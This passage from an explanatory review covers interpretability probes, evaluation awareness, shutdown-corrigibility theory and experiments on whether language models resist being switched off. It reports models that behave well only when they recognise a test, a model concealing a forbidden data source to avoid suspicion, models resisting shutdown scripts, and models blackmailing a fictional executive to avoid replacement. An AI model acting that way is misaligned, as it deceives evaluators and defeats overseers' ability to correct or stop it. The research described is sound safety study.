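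Researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with disguises that were absent from the training data. A linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the reconstruction had apparently lost some relevant information.

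The autoencoder did help in one respect, by revealing irrelevant formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers removed these differences before running the comparison. Otherwise the linear probe might have learned the formatting. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study, found that simple methods could also detect such flaws in the data, and that adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve results.

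The DeepMind result may show only that classifiers restricted to a few tidy concepts generalise worse than unrestricted ones. Autoencoders might still be good for exploring a model when nobody knows what is wrong with it, and Smith and colleagues kept them for that purpose. But they stopped prioritising improvements to the method and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. The result matters for safeguards because "harmful intent" is the kind of concept one would hope an autoencoder would find, and no small set of features captured it well.

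### Models that recognise tests

The best argument for reading a model's internals is that behavioral tests can be unreliable. A model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave well only for the test.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no misbehaviour. A standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials, gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 0.3 per cent. But if the model recognised 800 of the tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves elsewhere, only the other 200 count, and the limit rises to 1.5 per cent. Even 1.5 per cent is optimistic if those 200 were the less serious tests.

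IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in British government testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer (72 per cent) and disclosed more (11 per cent). Counting how often a model mentions being tested would therefore miss most of the cases in which it recognises a test.

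Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the report that accompanied the model, provides evidence on this question from the model's internals. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how features for things like "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. When researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception came partly from its awareness of being evaluated.

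Suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested lets researchers estimate how it would act without that representation, which ordinary testing cannot do. The estimate is rough because this kind of steering can also damage the model.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a much more detailed analysis in its card for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers used a tool that describes activations in English to look for unspoken awareness of being tested during automated safety tests, after removing tests that were obviously artificial. They found signs of awareness in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. They found it in seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work by Anthropic staff. In one test a user asked the model to help buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and, in its written reasoning, discussed nuclear proliferation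 as if the request were real, while the tool described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

It is unclear how far to trust the 7.6 per cent figure. The researchers also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but they called it somewhat noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the tool's descriptions. When they suppressed evaluation awareness in an earlier version of the model, it became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little.

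The same card describes two cases in which earlier versions covered up something they had done. In one, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search happened to return the answer to its task. It widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion, then submitted the answer without saying where it came from. No worrying features were active during the search, which suggests that the model found the answer by accident. Features for cheating and for avoiding suspicion became active afterwards. Somebody reading the model's reasoning could also have caught the concealment, because the model wrote there that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", but the features helped to separate the concealment from the accident.

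Labels for such features can mislead. In one transcript, researchers amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code" and the model searched for passwords less often, because it refused the task more often. In other settings, moderately amplifying such features made the bad action more likely. The researchers also struggled to trace changes in behaviour during training to particular internal features, and in some cases had more success searching the training data for key phrases.

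Later cards follow the same pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internals could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. By then Anthropic had been publishing this kind of evidence for most of a year, but that did not prevent Mythos 5 from attacking real targets in the British test that summer. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, based on several kinds of evidence, including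 interpretability, outside testing and monitoring during training.

### Amodei, Nanda and the 2027 target

Amodei's essay is the best-known case for relying on interpretability. He argued that a model's outward behaviour is poor evidence when developers are looking for deceit, and compared testing a model by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses in the model's safeguards. He bet strongly that the field would get there within five to ten years, and set Anthropic a nearer goal, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that this might be too late, since he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

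Nanda, who had once believed much the same, answered that this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. For systems much more intelligent than people, he doubts that any current approach will achieve high reliability, by which he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He would rather combine many imperfect methods, including reading and editing the model's written reasoning, questioning several copies separately, and setting traps.

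Amodei's essay had already partly answered Nanda's criticism, saying that interpretability isn't all or nothing and that each advance improves the chance of spotting a problem. Nanda conceded that he had initially attacked a stronger claim than Amodei explicitly made, and he still thinks the field deserves investment. They mainly disagree about whether the tools can become dependable enough to serve as the main safeguard.

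Commenters on Nanda's post gave a better argument for Amodei's side than the MRI comparison. Companies train commercial models to sound friendly and honest much more heavily than researchers train their test models. Text-based methods may therefore work better in experiments than in practice, and a model's internals may be a more faithful source than its text. If a safe model and a dangerous one give identical answers on every test, analyzing the answers can't tell them apart.

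In another exchange, one commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. The replies were that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts they cover, and that thousands of individually sensible pieces could still combine into something unexpected. The suggestion seems sound in principle but very far from feasible.

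Nanda's work has since moved further from seeking full understanding. Introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with him, Robert Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious version of the project was "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, a boring technique that works. In December 2025 he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team would now choose work it could check against measurable tasks on current models. He allows that AI systems might themselves do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research, and he doesn't feel able to predict the result.

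As of December 2026, published results fall well short of Anthropic's 2027 goal. The goal covers "most model problems", which is much broader than deception, the problem the best detectors target. In *AuditBench*, tools that read models' internals missed most of the planted flaws and helped least with the models trained hardest to conceal them. Those tests date from February, and both probes and methods that describe activations in words have improved since, so the goal could still be met if the deadline is the end of 2027. Meanwhile, model capabilities, the other side of the race Amodei described, have advanced about as fast as he feared. Help Net Security notes that Fable 5.2 recently completed, largely on its own, a calculation about black holes that had been too laborious for physicists to finish in 2003.

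### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden aim. An inspection finds nothing. If the inspection would catch such an aim with probability d, and never accuses a safe model, the remaining chance of danger is:

0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

If d is 50 per cent, roughly the level of the better tools in *AuditBench*, the risk falls from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent. At 95 per cent it falls to about 0.55 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent to about one in 9,000. A clean result can therefore justify a good deal of trust in principle, but only as much as the developer's evidence about d supports, and almost all of that evidence comes from planted flaws.

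One of the eight models in *Telling FIBS* shows how a figure for d can mislead. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but to behave normally with users on a free plan. The probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials (with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent) when they questioned it as a business customer, but only 2 per cent when they questioned it as a free user. The model may in some sense not have "believed" it had the goal in that setting, in which case the probe was reading it correctly. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have got a clean result and wrongly concluded that it had no hidden goal, even with a good probe.

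That is much less of a problem for monitoring, because the probe reads the model during the action that matters. Before release, an auditor has to find a situation that triggers the behaviour, and a better probe doesn't help with that search. Developers could measure d more realistically by including models with known flaws in their routine audits without telling the auditors, although the result would apply only to the kinds of flaw they planted.

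## Whether an AI system would accept being switched off: the theory

Developers can miss a dangerous aim when they inspect a model's internals, so they also need to be able to stop a system that is already running. An AI agent that can plan, write code and talk to its operators might be able to interfere with its off switch. Since 2015, researchers have studied when an agent would have a reason to do so, and whether they could design one without such a reason.

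Most of this work is mathematical and describes idealised agents that choose consistently. Real models may or may not resemble them. Such an agent "prefers" an outcome only in the sense that it reliably chooses it.

### Corrigibility and the argument for self-preservation

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "corrigibility", in a paper titled *Corrigibility*, to describe AI systems that tolerate or assist correction. A corrigible system must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair a broken off-button, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it, so any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

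Most goals seem to conflict with accepting being switched off, for a reason Stephen Omohundro set out in 2008. A system that is off can do nothing more for its goal, so staying on usually serves the goal better, whatever it is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't assume that the system has a survival instinct.

The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. An agent that maximises some quantity U will usually achieve less U if its programmers make it maximise something else, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Soares and colleagues add that this holds even if the agent is intelligent enough to realise that its programmers made a mistake. It still chooses according to its current goal, and correcting the mistake would usually mean less U.

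An incentive to resist shutdown matters only if the system can act on it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information that people could shut it down and no way to prevent it.

Soares and colleagues argue that penalising a system for blocking its off-button or deceiving people would leave its incentive to do so in place. The system would then gain by finding methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

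### Paying a system to shut down

Another approach is to make shutting down worth as much to the system as carrying on. Soares and colleagues considered an agent that gets its ordinary score if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. They proved that the agent has a reason to prevent the press if the fixed score is too low, and to cause it if the score is too high.

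An invented example shows how little room there can be between the two. Carrying on is worth 10, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the operators will press the button. The agent can cut this chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. Either kind of interference costs it 1, but only if it ends up carrying on. Its expected scores are:

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
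|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent does best by leaving the button alone only if its payoff for being switched off is between 7.75 and 10.25, and this range shrinks towards 10 as the agent loses less by interfering. If the payoff is too high, an agent that can't reach its own button could do something harmful to make people press it.

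A fixed payoff also goes out of date whenever the agent's prospects change. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed a correction that keeps adjusting it, called utility indifference. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent's score after a press is:

shutdown score + expected ordinary score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody presses

On average, the corrected shutdown payoff equals what the agent expects from carrying on, so it will give up nothing to change the chance of a press. But the correction also gives the agent a reason to get itself shut down whenever its luck is bad. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it simply watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The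 correction raises the shutdown payoff to match, and the agent now expects 10 however the coin lands.

The correction also makes the agent careless about whether the things it builds can be shut down. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't accept any inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because the correction compensates it for the lower shutdown score. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found a related weakness in a simpler version of utility indifference. Avoiding the button might bring the agent a slight benefit, for instance if it can reuse the button's hardware, and an indifferent agent has no reason to forgo that benefit.

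Shutdown is also hard to define for a system that has been acting in the world. An agent running a building site could endanger people by stopping every machine at once, but dismantling what it has started could take days, and part of the agent would have to stay on during that time. *Human Control* (2023) therefore distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and any subordinate systems have actually stopped. Soares and colleagues knew of no satisfactory solution.

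### The off-switch game

In all these designs, the agent's goal is settled. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead considers a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot learns something about what is best for them.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can bypass the switch and act at once, which gives the person some value U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting. The person then either lets the robot go ahead, for a value of U, or switches it off, for 0.

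For example, the robot might believe that its action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. If the person always judges correctly, they allow the good action and stop the bad one, and the three options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1.0
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8

Deferring gains 1.8 over acting, which equals the expected harm that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a person who judges perfectly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

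Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, they allow the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth:

0.7 × 4 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−6) × e = 2.8 − 4.6e

This is more than 1.0 as long as e is below 1.8/4.6, or about 0.39. The robot should therefore defer even to somebody who is wrong more than a third of the time. (A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled people who err mostly when little is at stake.)

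The robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is worth +4, acting yields 3.90 and deferring yields 3.96 − 4.02e, where e is the chance that the person errs, so it should defer only if the person errs less than about 1.5 per cent of the time. If it is certain, acting yields 4 and deferring yields 4(1 − e). A system certain of its goal therefore gains nothing by deferring, and loses if there is any chance that the person errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that people would sometimes want a system not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

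A robot with little idea of what people want is not much use to them, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the loss of value was sharper when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need for a fine balance between too much confidence and too little.

Later versions of the game relax other assumptions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing an imperfectly rational person leaves its switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) allows for private information and finds that the robot's incentives become unintuitive even under otherwise ideal conditions. In the example above, a person who can't tell whether the action is good and guesses has an error rate of 0.5, so deferring to them is worth 0.5,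 half as much as acting. This is a serious weakness for a safeguard, because overseers may be less able to judge a system's work the more advanced that work is.

The game also assumes that the robot already aims at the person's good, and that the person's choice is its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had earlier given an example of how uncertainty can fail. Programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The system could investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain only about what satisfies people, so it has no doubts about the goal of satisfaction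 itself, which was the programmers' mistake.

### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, approached the problem from the other direction, by asking which features of an agent's preferences cause the trouble. His agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These choices affect only how likely the press is. He assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

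- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and takes into account what it will choose next.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it is also indifferent to shifting probability from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
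- It prefers a better chance of whichever outcome it prefers.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause one.

That would be harmless if agents rarely had a preference either way, but another of Thornley's theorems suggests that they often will. It also assumes completeness, meaning that an agent with no preference between two options regards them as exactly equal. Any improvement to one of them, however small, then makes the agent prefer it.

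One example is an agent whose job is to discover facts, and which prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. It may discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. The agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, and so has a possible reason to interfere with the button.

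Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to interfere with the shutdown button, so the effort required protects the button less. For example, a useful agent should be willing to give up discovering 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow. If a shutdown tonight would prevent tomorrow's discoveries, the same agent would give up today's 50 facts to stop the shutdown.

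The most tempting condition to break is that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button. Developers could train it to leave the button alone, but Thornley doubts that this can provide real assurance, because training can punish only the kinds of interference that developers think of. The agent might learn to avoid only those methods, much as the coin-collecting agent learned a location, and still mislead its operators or get another system to block the button. Even a general aversion to interfering might be too weak when the agent has an unusually large amount to gain.

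### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes to drop completeness instead. People often have incomplete preferences. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music will probably still be unable to choose if the law firm adds £100 to the salary. They have no preference between the careers, but don't regard them as exactly equal.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, describes the design, in which the agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, whatever happens in them. With some further conditions, this implies that the agent behaves as if it can't affect its chance of being shut down at any given moment.

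In an invented example, a factory agent makes 10 items a day. If it allows shutdown, it will stop after one day with probability 0.9 and after two days with probability 0.1. Resisting swaps these probabilities but reduces its first-day output by one item.

| | If it runs for one day | If it runs for two days | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Resist | 9 | 19 | 18 |

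An ordinary maximiser compares the expected totals and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so is one item better in both columns. The design's main attraction is that the agent accepts being switched off even if developers got its other preferences wrong and making items is a bad goal.

The protection works only if resisting shutdown has a downside for the agent. An agent might still put its factory on top of the only off-button because that happened to be the most convenient place. Several off-buttons would probably prevent this kind of accident.

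To train such agents, Cullen and colleagues used small grids in which an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The agent plays each grid many times without remembering its earlier runs, and its reward for a coin is:

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (value of the coin / most it could collect in a run of that length)

Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in both of its first two runs. In the third run, the first factor is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. Varying the length increases the reward, but the agent can't alternate because it doesn't remember its earlier choices, so the best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

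Cullen and colleagues tested the agents on grids they had not seen in training. Neutrality was scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agent chose the two run lengths equally often. Usefulness was the share of available coins the agent collected in a run of the length it chose. Two types of reinforcement-learning agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness.

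These results show that developers can train this unusual pattern of choices and that it carries over to new examples of the same task, but not that a capable agent would keep it when it had a real opportunity to avoid shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a system assisting a person and argues for combining incomplete preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game.

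### An AI that aims to be switched off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (March 2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explores a stranger idea that other researchers had already suggested. The AI's main goal would be its own shutdown, and useful work would come second. A weak system would do the work because it can't shut itself down, while a dangerously capable one would shut itself down.

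A system whose only goal is to shut down is useless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses an agent from 2016 whose reward was negative everywhere except in a shutdown state, where it was zero. That agent was fairly safe, but would shut down immediately if it could.

Conitzer's remedy is to put the AI inside two nested sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and any ability that would worry the developers should provide a quick way out of it, to a simple off-button in the space between the two. For example, developers worried about unrestricted internet access can set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. If they worry about manipulation, they can provide puzzles about other people's thinking that are easier than manipulating a person.

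Conitzer offers an informal proof that developers using this scheme would never create a dangerous AI, but it needs four strong assumptions. Every dangerous level of ability must lie above some level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger. That system must press the button immediately. People must then stop building stronger systems.

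He doubts all four. Developers may fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, or abilities may advance suddenly. Training may produce a system that only appears to have the intended goal. A system with the right goal could still pursue it destructively, or first create other AI systems to ensure that its shutdown succeeded. After a shutdown, people might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system, which would defeat the purpose. The last worry seems realistic, since OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue in June 2026 after a monitoring tool flagged it.

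Conitzer also worries that an AI might work well for years, until people depended on it, and only then find a way to shut itself down. He suggests using escape routes that a system will find either at once or never. He presents the scheme as a possible addition to other safeguards and warns that it shouldn't give anyone false confidence.

### Whether the theory supports fears of catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that these results prove less than people think. Thorstad challenges the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent.

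He first examines the argument from self-preservation. Staying on may help an agent with one of its goals, but an agent may have many, including respect for what people want. To predict whether it would resist being switched off, one needs to know its goals and how much weight each has. The argument also has to hold in the particular situations where staying on would cause a catastrophe, which would be bad for a great many goals.

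This is a fair criticism of the step from self-preservation to extinction, but people could lose control of a system without coming close to that. An agent that evaded shutdown to finish an ordinary task might not do much harm, but its operators would still be unable to stop it.

Thorstad objects to Thornley's argument because a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to stay on until somebody asks it to shut down. The request is evidence that staying on would be harmful, and an agent with some respect for human wishes may also not want to defy it. Such an agent would not meet Thornley's condition that an agent doesn't care about interfering with the shutdown button.

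In the off-switch game, a person's request can change whether the robot should let itself be switched off. If the robot gives its action a 30 per cent chance of being bad and the person errs 10 per cent of the time, an attempt to switch it off should raise that chance to about 79 per cent. The expected value of acting then falls from 1.0 to about −3.9, so the robot should let itself be switched off. But if the robot had begun 99.9 per cent sure that the action was good, the same request would leave it more than 99 per cent sure, and acting would still be worth about 3.9.

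A request would have even less influence on an agent whose goal had nothing to do with human welfare, because the agent would learn only that somebody was about to switch it off. Thorstad accepts that his opponents could defend their position by assuming that agents will be badly mistaken about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, but he thinks they haven't yet justified this assumption. Thornley argues that it will be hard to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that this is far from total disregard, and compares such agents to his dog, which doesn't always obey him but won't eat him.

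Much of this disagreement is about the burden of proof. Thorstad is right that Thornley's theorem doesn't make catastrophe likely. But Thornley presents his theorems mainly as a guide for designers. To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, designers must be sure that it breaks at least one of the conditions. Thorstad describes a plausible way for an agent to break one, but doesn't show that training will reliably produce such an agent.

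He makes a more damaging criticism of a different theorem. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. They take any set of rewards that would make the agent shut down there, and swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The new set fits the training equally well but makes the agent stay on. If there are many such states, most possible sets of rewards would make the agent stay on.

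The conclusion that the agent will probably resist depends on assuming that it is equally likely to have learned any of these rewards. Thorstad points out that this assumption would make training useless as a guide to behaviour in new situations. An agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no less likely to steal an albino one. Current models generalise much better than that. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to an influential earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. A result about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how an agent with particular values will behave.

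### What the designs cost in performance

Thorstad also concludes that Thornley's design makes agents much less useful. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 4, while a perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent would average 51.

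Thorstad notes that the number of coins lost can grow without limit. The share lost stays below half when there are only two run lengths, but can be larger when there are more. Cullen and colleagues report that their reinforcement-learning agents were 11 and 18 per cent more useful than agents with ordinary training. This doesn't answer the objection, because their measure compares an agent only with what was possible in the run length it chose. They say that expected coins would better match the everyday meaning of usefulness, but they rejected that measure because an agent that did well on it would have to prefer longer runs, and might then resist shutdown.

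Thorstad likens the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he ends up in jail, he will be better off not having paid. The dodger ignores that paying makes jail less likely. The comparison doesn't quite show that the neutral agent is irrational. The dodger is mistaken because he would much prefer paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. The neutral agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, so it gives up nothing by its own standards. But the people who wanted the coins do lose something, which is enough for Thorstad's practical point.

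The loss is probably smaller outside the grids, where an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run. The theory implies that an agent without that choice would stop picking lengths at random and treat its chance of shutdown as fixed. It could still plan and carry out long projects, but it would make no effort to keep itself running, even when its users wanted it to, so people would have to keep it running. Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured this drawback, and call experiments in larger and more realistic environments a priority.

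Conitzer expects that an AI with his shutdown goal would soon give up trying to escape and get on with its work. But he worries that a company might leave the goal out to save the little time the AI would waste on those attempts.

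## Tests of whether current models resist being switched off

Since 2025, researchers have directly tested whether language models resist being switched off. They give a model some work, tell it partway through that it is about to be shut down, and record what it does.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known of these tests. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. A run counted as resistance if the model still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

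The models had instructions to solve the problems and none to accept the shutdown, so this result is not very surprising. The researchers then tried more explicit instructions:

- When the prompt told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.
- When it made clear that they should comply even if this interfered with their current task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs.
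- The strictest version, which Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes, said that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent.

The second instruction leaves little room for misunderstanding, so Grok 4's 67 per cent is the hardest of these results to attribute to confusion.

In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a similar test, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if its next action was to run the command. With no instruction about shutdown, it complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. In the rest it often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which falls well short of sabotage. Warning the model that it must allow a shutdown raised compliance to 84 per cent. In the remaining runs its written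 reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or not losing its progress.

The researchers then told the model that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and that it should keep running the command. They added the second part because the model had sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently believing that this was how to shut down. Compliance rose to 100 per cent and stayed there when they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under both sets of instructions, in 500 runs each. When the shutdown came only after the maths was finished, all three models complied without any special instructions.

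Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the test gives little evidence of a wish to survive, and that it points to accidents caused by unclear instructions. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than theirs, even in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version of the test, so small differences in wording can matter a lot.

One of the original researchers has since replied that the two teams largely agree. Palisade had attributed the resistance to something like a drive to complete the task, and had never claimed that the models wanted to survive. The researcher adds that, with so many possible prompts, somebody can find one that eliminates almost any particular behaviour, but finding it doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred or when it might return. This seems right, and the same applies to prompts that produce alarming behaviour,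 so it matters how long researchers had to search for them. Palisade found its result on about the second attempt.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested in 2025 whether models would harm someone to avoid replacement. They gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). In a more extreme version, most models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die.

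VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* reports that explicit instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96 to 37 per cent. Explicit instructions had helped more in the maths test.

The usual objection is that the scenario was contrived. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (August 2026) argues that researchers deliberately removed every ethically acceptable way out to provoke a rare behaviour, and notes that Anthropic had not seen such blackmail in practice. This is a good reason not to treat 96 per cent as a forecast. But the researchers had removed only the acceptable ways of avoiding shutdown, so a model could still answer its email and let the shutdown happen, as a well-behaved one should have done.

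Claude blackmailed the executive 55.1 per cent of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it concluded that it was in a test. This also makes it hard to explain the blackmail as role-play by models that recognised the scenario as fictional. The comparison depends on what Claude wrote about its situation, which may not reflect everything that influenced it.

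### From resistance to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. But he argues that this is little evidence that future models would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe, and gives four reasons, all about the maths test. First, the task involved no significant harm. Second, it was a single task in a single study. Third, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually risky, and the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Fourth, Google DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the behaviour.

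His best point is that the resistance did no harm. A model that ignores a shutdown to finish some maths may well stop if carrying on would kill people. The emergency-alert scenario is an obvious counterexample, although it was fictional and deliberately extreme.

His point about Grok 4 holds only for models instructed to accept shutdown. Without that instruction, the three most capable models all resisted, which is worrying if the tendency grows with capability. DeepMind's follow-up doesn't help much here because it left out Grok 4, and o3's resistance rate had already fallen to 2 per cent under Palisade's first instruction. The complaint that the tests relied on a single task was fair, but newer work has partly addressed it.

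### Models released since

Claude models used to fail the blackmail test, but Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that every model since Haiku 4.5 has passed with a score of zero.

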